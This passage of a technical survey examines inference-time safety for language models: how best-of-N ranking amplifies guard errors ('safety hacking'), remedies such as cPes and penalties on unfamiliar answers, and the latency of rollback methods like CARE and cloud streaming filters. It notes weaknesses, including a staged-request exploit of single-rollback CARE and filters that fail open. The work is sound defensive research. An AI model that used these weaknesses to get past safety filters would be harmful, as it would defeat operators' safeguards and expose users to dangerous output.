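because an unsafe answer cannot win if at least one safe answer scores above t and no unsafe one does. Both limits hold for every t, so one can use whichever t gives the tightest result.

Suppose that 1% of all samples are unsafe, pass the guard and outscore every safe answer. Set t to the highest reward that an accepted safe answer can get, so that S = 0 and U = 0.01. The lower limit becomes 1 − 0.99^N:

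| Candidates | Chance of selecting an unsafe answer, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A more accurate guard only means that the problem appears in larger searches. If one draw in 1,000 is of this kind, the chance of drawing at least one reaches 95% at about 3,000 candidates. Even tiny errors in the reward model can be enough, since an unsafe answer needs only a slightly higher score to be selected. Wachi and colleagues prove that the average errors of both models can shrink towards zero while a large enough search still selects an unsafe answer almost every time.

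Usually some safe answers score highly too, and the outcome then depends on whether safe or unsafe answers have the longer tail of high rewards. If the level t can be raised as N grows so that the expected number of safe answers above it falls to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without bound, the chance of safety hacking approaches 100%. In the reverse case, the upper limit on that chance falls to zero, so the chance does too.

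In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of draws were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the guard rejected the other 60%. The safe answers had a higher average true reward, 0.8 against 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe ones. The system selected an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both groups, the rate fell to zero by 32 candidates.

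### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested the idea on 714 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks, with another 179 prompts for calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3 was the guard and accepted answers with a safety score of at least 0.95. A reward model called Beaver ranked the accepted answers, and the HarmBench classifier judged whether the selected answer was unsafe. The rates below exclude cases in which the guard rejected every candidate.

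Selection can end in an unsafe answer in two ways. Either no safe answer is among the accepted candidates, or an unsafe one outscores the best safe one. Wachi and colleagues counted the two separately, and repeated the ranking with a newer reward model called Skywork:

| | One candidate | 256 candidates, Beaver | 256 candidates, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer accepted | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
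| Unsafe answer outscored a safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total, with rounding | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The larger search reduced cases without a safe option from 9.1% to 1.6%. Bad choices more than cancelled this benefit with Beaver, but not with Skywork.

Both reward models ranked the same answers after the same guard had made the same decisions, and the same classifier labelled the results, so the difference between 13.4% and 6.8% can come only from the ranking. A larger search is therefore not necessarily less safe, and the guard's accuracy alone is not enough to predict whether it will be. An operator who replaces the reward model to get more helpful answers may change the system's safety without changing the guard.

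Beaver's project trained separate models for helpfulness and harm, and the version used here scores helpfulness, so it may well score an answer that complies with a harmful prompt above one that refuses. But two reward models are too few to show what makes one safer than another. Skywork's good result at 256 candidates also doesn't guarantee a good result at 10,000, because the larger sample would include rarer answers.

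The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes. "Safety hacking" in this experiment means that Llama Guard 3 accepted an answer and HarmBench flagged it, so some cases may be HarmBench's false alarms. If Beaver gives higher scores to long, detailed answers and HarmBench tends to flag them, selection will raise the measured rate even if the answers are no more dangerous. The experiment avoids the circularity of the CARE tests, because the HarmBench classifier played no part in choosing the answers. A second evaluator, GPT-5 mini, rated answers for safety and usefulness together, and its ratings also got worse as Beaver's search grew. Human labels for the 714 final answers from each reward model would have been stronger evidence.

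Replacing Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma gave a weaker version of the same result. With Beaver ranking, the unsafe share of accepted answers rose from 12.1% with one candidate to 14.8% with 256. The standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, so this increase is weak evidence on its own. The increase users would see is larger, because ShieldGemma rejected the only candidate in 14.2% of cases but rejected all 256 in only 1.3%. If those cases count as safe refusals, unsafe answers rose from about 10.4% to 14.6% of all requests. When the accepted candidates included both safe and unsafe answers, the ranking selected an unsafe one 35% of the time.

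### Keeping the choice close to random

If the ranking can amplify the guard's mistakes, one remedy is to limit how much the ranking matters. Choosing at random among the accepted answers would cause no amplification at all. The chance of an unsafe answer would simply equal the unsafe share of the accepted answers, κ. Wachi and colleagues show that for any other way of choosing, the chance differs from κ by at most

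√((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

The coverage coefficient C is 1 for a random choice and grows as the choice concentrates on fewer answers. The limit does not depend on N, so a method that keeps C low stays within the limit no matter how many candidates it draws.

Their method, constrained pessimistic sampling or cPes, caps extreme rewards and then gives each accepted answer a weight of (reward − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The program picks λ so that the weights average 1, and draws an answer in proportion to its weight. A larger β spreads the choice more widely. For four accepted answers with invented rewards, the probabilities are:

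| Reward | Best-of-N | cPes, β = 1 | cPes, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 87.5% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 18.8% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

In the simulation, κ is 2.5%. The rewards lie between 0 and 4 after capping, so with β = 1, C is at most 5. The formula then limits the chance of an unsafe answer to 34%. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit of 12.5%, because with these settings no answer can be more than five times as likely as under a random choice. The measured rate of unsafe answers with β = 1 stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% for every number of candidates. With β = 0.02, which is close to taking the maximum, the rate reached 15.2% at 8,192 candidates.

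cPes protects against an unreliable reward model, but because it does not identify which accepted answers are unsafe, it also limits the benefit of a reliable one. With Skywork as the reward model and 256 candidates, cPes selected an unsafe answer in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. The answers Skywork ranked highest were safer than the average accepted answer, and cPes chose them less often.

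Huang and colleagues had already used the same kind of weighting without a guard. They prove that their method's performance never drops below a fixed level as N grows. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy did not fall. Soft best-of-N is a simpler way to reduce the influence of the top score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates in each of 60 cases. No single setting was best for both completing the task and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, so the paper describes the benefit as modest.

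### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Reward models make more mistakes on text unlike their training data. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers. On unusual answers its predictions are worse, and the size of the error becomes the penalty:

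adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error

The system then takes the highest adjusted score. This leaves it free to pick a clear winner, whereas Huang and colleagues' method spreads the choice over many answers, which Yu and colleagues consider too conservative. They tested "caution" on three reasoning benchmarks with up to 512 candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates and at 512:

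| Selection by | GSM8K: best, at 512 | MATH-500: best, at 512 | BigBench-Hard: best, at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Smallest penalty only | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, the source of its training prompts, and about half of it on BigBench-Hard. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best. In one example, a wrong answer scored higher than 99.8% of all answers. It was long and set out its reasoning in steps, but it did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it far down the ranking.

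Yu and colleagues expect the method to work for safety too, but they did not test this. An unusual answer to a mathematics problem is often wrong, but an unusual answer to a harmful prompt may be the safe one, because a model under attack may usually comply and only rarely refuse. A network trained on that model's typical output could then penalise the safest candidate. Training it only on safe answers might avoid this, but it would then depend on the judgement of whoever labelled them.

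### Several reward models, or fewer candidates

A system can also score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score, so that an unsafe answer needs a high score from every model. In the earlier case, 1% of samples are unsafe, accepted and overrated. If two further models each overrate a tenth of these answers, independently of each other, all three models overrate only 0.01% of samples. The chance of selecting one from 100 candidates falls from 63% to 1%, but it rises to 63% again with 10,000 candidates. If all three models learned from the same data and overrate the same answers, the extra models make no difference, and the chance is still 63% with 100 candidates and almost 100% with 10,000. Khalaf and colleagues list such ensembles among the remedies that have had varying success. Ensembles also require an extra scoring pass for each added model.

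Drawing fewer candidates is the remedy that takes the least compute. In the 1% case, drawing ten candidates instead of 100 reduces the chance of an unsafe choice from 63% to 10%. But a small N also leaves more prompts without any safe candidate, as the 9.1% in the first column of the experiment shows. Huang and colleagues note that the turning point may be impossible to know in practice, especially for an individual prompt.

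An operator can look for warning signs by estimating, as Wachi and colleagues suggest, how many safe and unsafe answers a search of a given size would produce at high reward levels. If the unsafe ones become common at those levels before the safe ones do, a larger search will probably make the selected output less safe. The operator therefore needs safety labels for the highest-scoring accepted answers, few of which would appear in a random sample.

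### What carries over to rollback

Wachi and colleagues' theory assumes that the system draws complete answers independently, then filters and ranks them once. They exclude beam search, tree search and other stepwise methods. Applying the theory to rollback is therefore conjecture, and how plausible it is depends on the kind of loop.

When a loop accepts the first segment that passes the guard, each retry is another chance for an unsafe segment to pass by mistake, but no second score favours such segments. If the system instead draws several segments after a rollback and keeps the one with the highest reward, that selection can favour unsafe segments the guard missed and so amplify the effect of its errors.

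Suppose an answer has five segments, and 1% of the versions of each segment are unsafe but still accepted and ranked above all safe ones. With one version per segment, 4.9% of answers would contain such a segment. Choosing the best of four versions of each segment raises this to 18%. Choosing among four whole answers would also give 18% if one such segment were enough to rank an answer first, because both methods draw 20 segments in total. Stepwise search could do worse if unsafe segments make further unsafe segments more likely, because every later candidate continues from the segment the system kept. When whole answers are sampled separately, an unsafe segment in one doesn't affect the others. Wachi and colleagues also suspect that repeated steering towards high scores could amplify errors more strongly, but they have no results on this.

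Some rollback systems rank candidates by safety score, which partly protects them because plain refusals usually score very high. If the model produces any refusals, an unsafe answer has to score higher still to be selected. The same preference for empty refusals makes this rule unhelpful on ordinary questions. The protection is weakest after a compliant opening, where refusals are rare and the guard may give its most confident wrong scores to fluent, harmless-looking text. Testing this would mean running a rollback system with one, four and sixteen candidates per segment and having people label the final answers.

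## What rollback and search cost in time and compute

Checking and rewriting text makes a service slower and more expensive to run, in ways that a single overhead figure may not show. The user waits longer for the first visible word, and the text may pause partway through while the system replaces a rejected passage. The servers do extra work even when the user notices nothing, and a small share of requests takes several times as long as the rest. Reducing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, generating candidates in parallel shortens the wait but adds work for the servers.

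### A simple model of the wait

Suppose a system writes a segment of b tokens at v tokens per second, spends g seconds on a guard check and shows the segment only if it passes. If a segment takes A attempts on average, the average wait for it is

A × (b/v + g)

If the model generates 40-token segments at 50 tokens per second and each check takes 0.1 seconds, one attempt takes 0.9 seconds. Without a guard, the first token would appear after 0.02 seconds, excluding prompt processing, which takes the same time in both cases. The table applies these timings to the ordinary and difficult prompts from the calculation of retry limits, where the guard rejected 6.65% and 85.7% of attempts respectively, with five attempts allowed.

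| | Ordinary prompt | Difficult prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts at the first segment | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Average wait before anything appears | 0.96 s | 3.4 s |
| Average tokens generated for the segment | 43 | 150 |
| Chance of using all five attempts | 1 in 51,000 | 54% |
| Wait if it uses all five | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |

Retries add little time on ordinary prompts. An answer of five such segments takes 4.0 seconds without a guard and an average of 4.8 seconds with one. Checks account for about two thirds of the increase.

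The average wait is also a poor guide to the slowest requests. If 5% of requests are difficult, the average wait for the first segment is 1.1 seconds, but 2.7% of requests wait the full 4.5 seconds. Operators therefore often track the wait that 99% of requests stay within, which here is 4.5 seconds. Allowing three attempts instead of five would lower it to 2.7 seconds.

A delay later in the answer bothers a human reader less. Someone who reads four words a second needs 7.5 seconds to read a 40-token segment, which is about 30 English words, and even five attempts at the next segment finish within that time. Shortening the first segment would therefore do most to make the service feel faster, but it would leave the guard even less text to judge where it already has the least. If another program is waiting for the output, every pause adds its full length to the wait.

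### Retries in sequence and candidates in parallel

Each sequential retry starts only after the previous candidate has failed its check, so the waits add up. Generating several candidates in parallel takes about as long as generating one, because the GPU reads the model's weights from memory to compute a token, and each read can serve several texts at once. The table compares three ways to use up to five candidates, assuming the guard can also check several texts together in 0.1 seconds.

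| Strategy | Longest wait | Average tokens, ordinary prompt | Average tokens, difficult prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.5 s | 43 | 150 |
| Five at once | 0.9 s | 200 | 200 |
| One, then four at once if it fails | 1.8 s | 51 | 177 |

All three strategies are equally likely to find a segment that passes and, if the system picks at random among the passing segments, equally likely to deliver an unsafe one. The mixed strategy looks best for most chat services because it removes most of the worst delay and adds only eight tokens to an ordinary segment. Drawing five candidates at once for every segment would more than quadruple the generation work on ordinary prompts. On a busy server, the GPU already uses each read of the weights to serve many users, so extra candidates slow everyone down.

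Parallel candidates also need memory. In Llama 3 8B at the usual 16-bit precision, the KV cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token. If the prompt and the accepted text come to 2,000 tokens, five 40-token candidates with separate caches need about 1.3 gigabytes. If they share the cache for those 2,000 tokens, they need about 0.29 gigabytes. Sharing also avoids processing the same 2,000 tokens five times. Sequential rollback gets the same saving by keeping the cache for the accepted text.

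### What RAIN, the reset token and CARE cost

Published measurements use different units, models and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Li and colleagues report that RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation on LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times as long on LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times as long on LLaMA-2 70B. They link the decline to the models' safety, which is plausible because the search can stop once it finds text that scores well. But the models also differ in size, and three ratios are not enough to separate the two explanations.

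RAIN slows generation throughout the answer. A model that normally writes 50 tokens per second would produce about nine words per second with RAIN, which is still faster than most people read. But the operator needs about four times the GPU time for every answer, including harmless ones, because RAIN runs a search before finalizing each piece of text. Li and colleagues suggest using RAIN to generate training data and fine-tuning the model on it, so that the extra computation is done once for training instead of for every answer.

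Zhang and colleagues measured their reset-trained Llama model on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. On the harmful test prompts, the first token the user keeps arrived about a second later on average than with the baseline. Since the model reset on about half of these prompts, the typical delay after a reset was probably closer to two seconds. Effective throughput, the number of useful tokens per second, fell by about 12%. By comparison, generating two answers and keeping the safer one roughly doubles the generation work.

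The program can reduce both the added wait and the lost throughput by adding a fixed number, called a logit bias, to the reset token's raw score at every step. A bias of −5 divides the odds of a reset by about 148, which removes most uncertain resets but keeps most of the nearly certain ones. A reset probability of 50% falls to 0.7%, while one of 99.9% falls only to 87%. In the tests, a bias of −5 recovered most of the lost time and throughput at a similar level of safety. Unsafe answers doubled only at −20, the strongest setting. On ordinary prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset, resets had almost no effect on throughput and a small effect on the wait.

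The one-second figure excludes the delay from buffering. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the program looks for the reset token after the model has finished, so a service that follows the procedure exactly cannot stream its output. At 50 tokens per second, a 200-token answer would stay hidden for four seconds. A service that streams anyway shows users drafts that it may then withdraw.

To keep the result independent of the hardware, Hu and colleagues measure CARE's delay in wait tokens, which count the initial buffer and every regenerated one. With a 40-token buffer, the averages were:

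| Change on the next attempt | Average wait tokens | Regenerated buffers per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain resampling) | 66.2 | 0.65 |
| Reward-guided decoding, β = 10 | 61.1 | 0.53 |
| Contrastive decoding, α = 1 | 57.7 | 0.44 |
| Self-criticism | 57.1 | 0.43 |

Plain resampling does nothing extra on a retry, but it caused the longest wait because it failed more often and needed more retries. The wait was also uneven across users. With plain resampling, 10.06% of the final answers were still flagged, and these had probably used all five retries, which would account for 0.50 of the average 0.65 regenerated buffers per answer. About one user in ten would then have waited an extra 200 tokens, or four seconds at 50 tokens per second, while most of the others would have waited for no more than the initial 40.

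Wait tokens count only the generator's output, so they omit other computation that adds delay. Contrastive decoding runs a second 7-billion-parameter model, and self-criticism has to process a new prompt that contains the rejected answer. Reward-guided decoding needs a guard score for each of ten candidate tokens at every step, or 400 scores for one regenerated buffer. Its true delay could be far longer than the table suggests.

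The regular guard checks are missing too, and they can take more arithmetic than generating the answer. Suppose the query has 100 tokens, the guard's instructions have 400, and the guard checks a 400-token answer every 20 tokens. If it reprocesses everything each time, it processes 14,200 tokens over 20 checks, while the generator processes 500. Arithmetic per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so Hu and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter guard would do about 53 times as much arithmetic as their 7-billion-parameter generator. The difference in time is much smaller, because a GPU can process existing tokens all at once but has to generate new ones one at a time.

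### One rollback and no further checks

Hu and colleagues designed a single-intervention variant of CARE, which rolls back only once, to reduce the number of guard calls. They compared it with the full loop using contrastive decoding at five strengths. Each cell of the table lists the full loop first and the single rollback second.

| Strength α | Harmful responses | Quality score | Wait tokens |
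|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.06%, 10.72% | 58.3, 57.4 | 66.2, 39.9 |
| 0.25 | 9.76%, 10.72% | 56.9, 57.3 | 65.4, 39.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.17%, 9.53% | 57.7, 57.8 | 65.5, 39.9 |
| 0.75 | 7.32%, 9.57% | 54.5, 51.0 | 62.3, 39.9 |
| 1 | 4.57%, 3.54% | 49.6, 45.4 | 57.7, 39.9 |

With a single rollback, the wait stays at about 40 tokens at every strength, probably because nothing checks the text after the rollback, so the program no longer has to hold it back. Up to a strength of 0.5, the single rollback nearly matches the full loop in safety and quality, but neither version removes much harm. At the two highest strengths, the single rollback loses roughly four points of quality because the change affects the rest of the answer instead of one buffer.

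The saving depends on the user not attacking the system. One detection switches the guard off for the rest of the answer, so a user could ask for something mildly objectionable first and the dangerous part later, when the altered decoding would be the only protection left. BeaverTails prompts are not designed to exploit this, so the test does not measure the risk.

### Ways to spend less

Best-of-N discards most of its candidates, so a system can save work by stopping the weak ones early. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) describes a method that starts many answers together, scores them while they are unfinished and stops those with the lowest scores. The timing depends on the GPU's memory, because answers take up more memory as they get longer and stopping some makes room for the rest.

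Generating 16 complete answers of 400 tokens each takes 6,400 tokens. If the program stops half of the remaining candidates after 50, 100 and 200 tokens, it generates only 2,000 tokens and still has two finished answers to choose from. This mainly saves compute and memory. The user waits almost as long because the chosen answer must still be generated in full, unless the 16 candidates would otherwise have to run in several batches.

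Discarding low-scoring candidates before they are finished works only if early scores predict final ones. The best answer survives if its partial score stays above the cutoff at every decision. Early safety scores are doubtful predictors because a refusal may still look like compliance at the start of an answer. The first candidates should therefore be discarded late enough that the scorer can tell whether they comply.

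Changes to the guard can save more compute. In the example above, a guard with its own KV cache reads each token once, so it processes about 900 tokens instead of 14,200. The instructions and the query have to come first in its input, because cached results remain valid only while everything before them stays the same. Even with the cache, the 13-billion-parameter guard would do over three times as much arithmetic as the generator. A guard with 0.6 billion parameters, the size of the smallest Qwen3Guard, would do about 15% as much as the generator. In the Qwen team's 2025 tests, the smallest streaming version's average F1 on responses was only about two points below that of the 8-billion-parameter version. That loss seems acceptable for most uses, though an average over benchmarks may hide a larger loss on attacks. Hu and colleagues suggest smaller guards, prompt caching and batched checks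 to reduce CARE's overhead, but they did not measure how much the first two would save.

Checking less often reduces the work in the same way but requires a longer buffer. If the guard runs every c tokens and needs d harmful tokens to recognise the harm, up to c + d harmful tokens may exist when it reacts, and the buffer must be at least that long to remove them all. With CARE's 40-token buffer, a check every 20 tokens leaves the guard 20 tokens to recognise the harm, while a check every 40 tokens would leave it none.

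A system can also check one segment while the generator writes the next. If the check takes 0.1 seconds, the generator writes five more tokens in that time, and the program discards them if the segment fails. With no failures, a five-segment answer would finish after 4.1 seconds instead of 4.5. The first segment doesn't appear any sooner, because the user still has to wait for its check. The two models need enough GPU capacity to run at the same time without slowing each other down.

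### Showing text at once and withdrawing it later

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and Amazon Bedrock both hold text back for checking by default, but customers can turn this off to avoid the initial wait. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, Azure's default filter collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. The alternative, Asynchronous Filter, sends each token immediately and checks it in the background. Bedrock offers the same choice between synchronous and asynchronous modes, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

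In the asynchronous modes, the filter stops the answer once it detects a violation, but the user may already have received part of the answer. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is roughly 250 tokens, or six times the length of CARE's buffer. AWS gives no such limit in its description of the mode. The signal does not erase text that has already been displayed, so Microsoft recommends that the customer's application remove it.

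How much a person has read when the signal arrives depends on where the harm begins. These examples again assume that the model writes 50 tokens per second and the user reads four words per second. If the answer is harmful from the first word, a signal after 250 tokens arrives five seconds into the answer, when the user has read about 20 words. If the harm begins at token 200, the signal arrives by the ninth second, when someone reading from the top has read about 36 words and is still far from the harmful passage. Removing harmful text quickly can therefore protect a person who comes across it by accident. It does not stop someone who wants the text, because a simple program can save the stream as it arrives, and 1,000 characters may be enough for dangerous instructions.

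Bedrock's asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, because masking has to happen before the text is sent. On Azure, an application can build its own buffer. The filter regularly reports how far it has checked the text, and the application could hide everything after that point.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. Microsoft once limited the asynchronous filter to approved customers but now offers it to all. Some developers may switch to it for convenience without weighing the risk. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting guide for the AI SDK software toolkit, treats the default mode's large chunks as a fault and passes on users' advice to switch to the asynchronous filter. If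 the only problem is that text appears in bursts, an application can keep the default mode and display each checked chunk gradually.

Microsoft says that if Azure's filter is down or does not finish in time, the request completes without filtering and the response carries an error message. Unfiltered output can then get through unless the application checks for that message.

Both platforms' filters block text without rewriting it, so a customer who wants a retry has to send a new request. Azure charges for the prompt and for the tokens generated before the filter blocked the output. A customer who needed five attempts with a 2,000-token prompt to get one answer would pay for 10,000 prompt tokens, plus all the discarded text.
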